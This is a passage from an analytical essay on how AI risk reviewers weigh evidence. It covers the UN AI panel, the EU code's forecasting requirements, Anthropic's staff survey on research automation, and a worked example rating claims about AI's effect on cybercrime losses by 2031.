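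The anchor also seems to contain a mistake. The main text describes the median, 1.2% a year by 2030, as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include growth from every other source. US productivity of this kind has grown by a little under 1% a year in recent decades, so if the footnote is right, AI accounts for only a small part of the 1.2%.

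The panel ends by listing areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, the misuse of biology and chemistry by non-state groups, and whether governance measures work. Loss of control is not on the list, even though the panel calls it an unsolved problem elsewhere. The list gives only examples, but a rating beside each finding would have shown how confident the panel is about loss of control.

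The panel's first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026) press release. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the assessment should inform a meeting of governments in New York in May. The panel's work will also inform the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that called for the panel. None of the shorter briefs the panel has proposed so far covers how to weigh evidence. A confidence scale would be easier to introduce in the first assessment than in a later one, when readers will want to compare findings from year to year.

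### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to makers of the most capable models and names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

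Companies that sign the code must gather "model-independent information" as well as test their models. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of general trends, and interviews or panels with experts. The example forecasts cover inputs to AI development, such as computing power and energy, rather than harm.

A company also has to forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. It has to state its assumptions.

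The code lists forecasts and expert panels as options, so a company could do a literature review and never convene a panel. If it does convene one, the code doesn't prescribe a protocol, so an informal call with three sympathetic consultants might count as much as a careful IDEA exercise. Companies must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. Requiring them to publish the questions they asked and each expert's individual answers would take them little effort and would let outsiders judge the panel.

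### Sixteen members of staff

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. None of the employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, and Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

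These employees used the model every day, so they had evidence that no outside expert could match. But Anthropic chose and employs them, and they could guess how a yes would affect the release. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. People can even get the direction of that effect wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%.

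The survey would have been more useful if it had collected observations as well as opinions, as Schünemann and colleagues recommend for doctors. Each employee could have listed the research tasks the model finished unaided that week and the ones it abandoned. Anthropic could also have scored the answers once the three months ended in May 2026.

In 2025 several developers added safeguards before releasing models because they couldn't rule out, using tests and expert judgement, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The company assessing automated research also had to rule out a danger, but it accepted 16 opinions as enough to do so. The UN panel notes that developers set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

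### One claim: AI will raise cybercrime losses by 2031

None of these documents shows how each stream of evidence contributed to the wording of any one claim. A claim about cybercrime is a good one to try this with because cybercrime, unlike loss of control, is counted every year.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the losses that victims report to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Chatbots spread over the same years, but reported losses had already roughly tripled in the three years before ChatGPT, from about $3.5 billion in 2019. The rise since 2022 therefore doesn't show that AI is increasing losses.

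The Institute asked its LEAP panel for conditional forecasts, in May and June 2026:

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid progress, the experts also gave a one in four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031.

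Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 27% a year. Two more doublings at the same pace would take them to $84 billion in 2031, which is above the median forecast even for rapid progress. The forecasts imply growth of 14% or 22% a year. The experts may expect other causes of growth to fade. They may also be too cautious, as many forecasters of AI progress have been.

As with LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, the gap between the rows doesn't measure an effect of AI. Both scenarios contain AI, and the rows already differ by $6 billion in 2026, a year that was nearly half over when the experts answered. Faster progress could hardly have added that much in the remaining months.

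The third stream is SaferAI's cyber risk models, in which the AI systems of October 2025 raised estimated losses in seven of nine attack scenarios. The fourth is the argument over whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Bengio and colleagues call the balance uncertain, and the UN panel's examples show why. In early 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone with such a model can exploit flaws like this or repair them. Mozilla used advanced models to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

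However, most of the argument is about software flaws, while most reported losses come from deception. In the FBI's 2024 figures, fake investments and fraudulent business emails made up more than half of the $16.6 billion in reported losses. Ransomware accounted for only about $12 million, though that excludes lost business and unreported attacks. Fixing software flaws doesn't stop people from sending money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice. The argument is less balanced for deception, because scammers gain directly from cheap, convincing fakes. In one study, listeners took AI-generated voices for real people 80% of the time. The LEAP experts also named deception as a main cause of future losses.

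| Stream | What it supports | Main weakness | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | Losses are rising fast, to about $21 billion in 2025 | Can't separate AI from other causes; many victims don't report | Mostly, but the forecasts start from it |
| Conditional forecasts (LEAP) | $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, $70 billion with rapid | Compares two amounts of AI progress, so it has no case without AI | No. Forecasters start from the FBI's record, and those predicting high losses cite the attackers' advantage |
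| Risk models (SaferAI) | AI raises losses in seven of nine scenarios | Simulated experts supplied most of the numbers; defenders don't respond; benchmarks don't test deception | Partly. Different people, but similar crime statistics and assumptions about attackers |
| Attackers against defenders | AI makes deception cheaper; for hacking, it helps both sides | Gives a direction but no size | No. The forecasts and the models both rely on parts of it |

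### From four streams to one sentence

"AI will raise losses by 2031" could mean that losses will be higher in 2031 than in 2025, or that losses in 2031 will be higher than they would have been without AI. The reviewer first has to separate these two meanings.

The first claim, that losses will rise, can be rated "very likely" (at least 90%) on the IPCC's scale, with high confidence. Losses have risen for years, the experts expect them to more than double even with slow progress, and inflation alone would add several billion dollars.

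For the second, the reviewer has to decide how much the streams add to each other. Suppose she starts at even odds and judges each of the four streams to be twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they were independent, the odds would be

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or 94%

But the FBI's record barely separates AI from other causes, so its ratio is close to 1. The other three share much of the same reasoning about attackers, so she might count them as two pieces of evidence at most:

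2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or 80%

The first answer would be "very likely" and the second only "likely", and the difference comes entirely from the table's last column. The ratios of 2 are invented, so she shouldn't print the 80%. The calculation is meant to keep her from counting the same argument three times.

Next she looks for evidence against the claim. AI reduced losses in two of SaferAI's scenarios, but a quirk in the simulated experts' ranges partly explains that. Defenders have also made real gains, though these are mostly in software. Neither piece of evidence is strong enough to reverse the direction of the claim.

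Her entry might read:

> Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will very likely be higher in 2031 than in 2025 (high confidence). AI is likely to make them higher than they would otherwise be, mainly through fraud (medium confidence). The size of AI's effect is very uncertain. Experts' median forecast for 2031 is 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, but this difference is not an estimate of that effect (low confidence).

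Another reviewer could reasonably write "low confidence" in the second sentence. Under GRADE, the FBI's record would start at low certainty and drop to very low because it is indirect. The IPCC's scale allows higher confidence when people understand the mechanism and different methods agree on the direction, as is the case here. She should name the scale she used.

The first check comes soon, since the FBI usually publishes its annual figures in the spring. A 2026 total near $31 billion would suggest that the forecast for slow progress was too cautious. It would be little help in estimating AI's share of the fraud, because victims often can't tell whether a voice or message was fake. To estimate that share, investigators would have to examine a sample of fraud cases and record which ones used AI.

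### Should speculative evidence count at all?

Some people would object to the last three rows of that table because they think policy should be based on observed harm, and should not rely on forecasts and arguments until data supports them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a rule like this is biased towards doing nothing. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, some harms are easier for researchers to measure than others, and new kinds of harm have no past record. A high bar for evidence therefore excludes some kinds of risk, however serious they are. The paper also notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

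There are also serious reasons to set a high bar for evidence. A forecast can sound authoritative and still be badly wrong. For example, a regulator who had relied on the forecast for the novice biology trial would have expected about five times as many people with language models to succeed as actually did. Speculation also attracts people with something to sell. The UN panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what AI can do, including when they explain layoffs. A government that accepts dramatic claims without checking them may adopt harmful rules that are hard to repeal.

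Including all the evidence and marking the weak evidence "low confidence" is a common compromise that works for cybercrime but not for catastrophes, because a poorly supported probability multiplied by an enormous harm still gives a large expected harm. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 under slow progress. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so that is an expected 656,000 deaths. The 2022 superforecasters' 0.01% gives 82,000. Either figure could dominate a government's risk register, and nobody can check which is closer to the truth. The critics are right that including such numbers can do harm, even with a warning attached.

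A standard that accepts speculative benefits of AI but rejects speculative harms would tilt policy as surely as the one Casper and colleagues criticise. Governments routinely plan around forecasts of what AI will add to the economy, which also rest on models and opinion. The UN panel's report includes a projection that AI could raise output by 5% to 7% over ten years, a few pages from its warnings about losing control of AI.

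How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do with it. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation and argue that it should first aim to find out more, for example by making it easier for outsiders to study AI systems and by having companies report what they know. Such rules impose little burden if the feared harm turns out not to exist, so a plausible argument with stated premises is enough to justify them. Halting the development of a model is a much larger burden, and a government should want test results or incidents that bear directly on the danger before it does so. The exception is irreversible harm, because it would be too late to act after an incident. Better evidence reviews won't settle what to do in that case, because people disagree about whether it is worse to act on a false alarm or to wait too long.

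A reviewer can still accept a speculative claim on certain conditions. Whoever makes the claim should write out its premises, give the evidence bearing on each, and name something that could happen in the next few years that would make them less confident. The argument about loss of control can meet all three conditions, since its supporters can list abilities that would worry them if models acquired them and reassure them if models didn't. Someone who says only that AI "could end civilisation", or that it "will obviously stay under control", meets none of these conditions.
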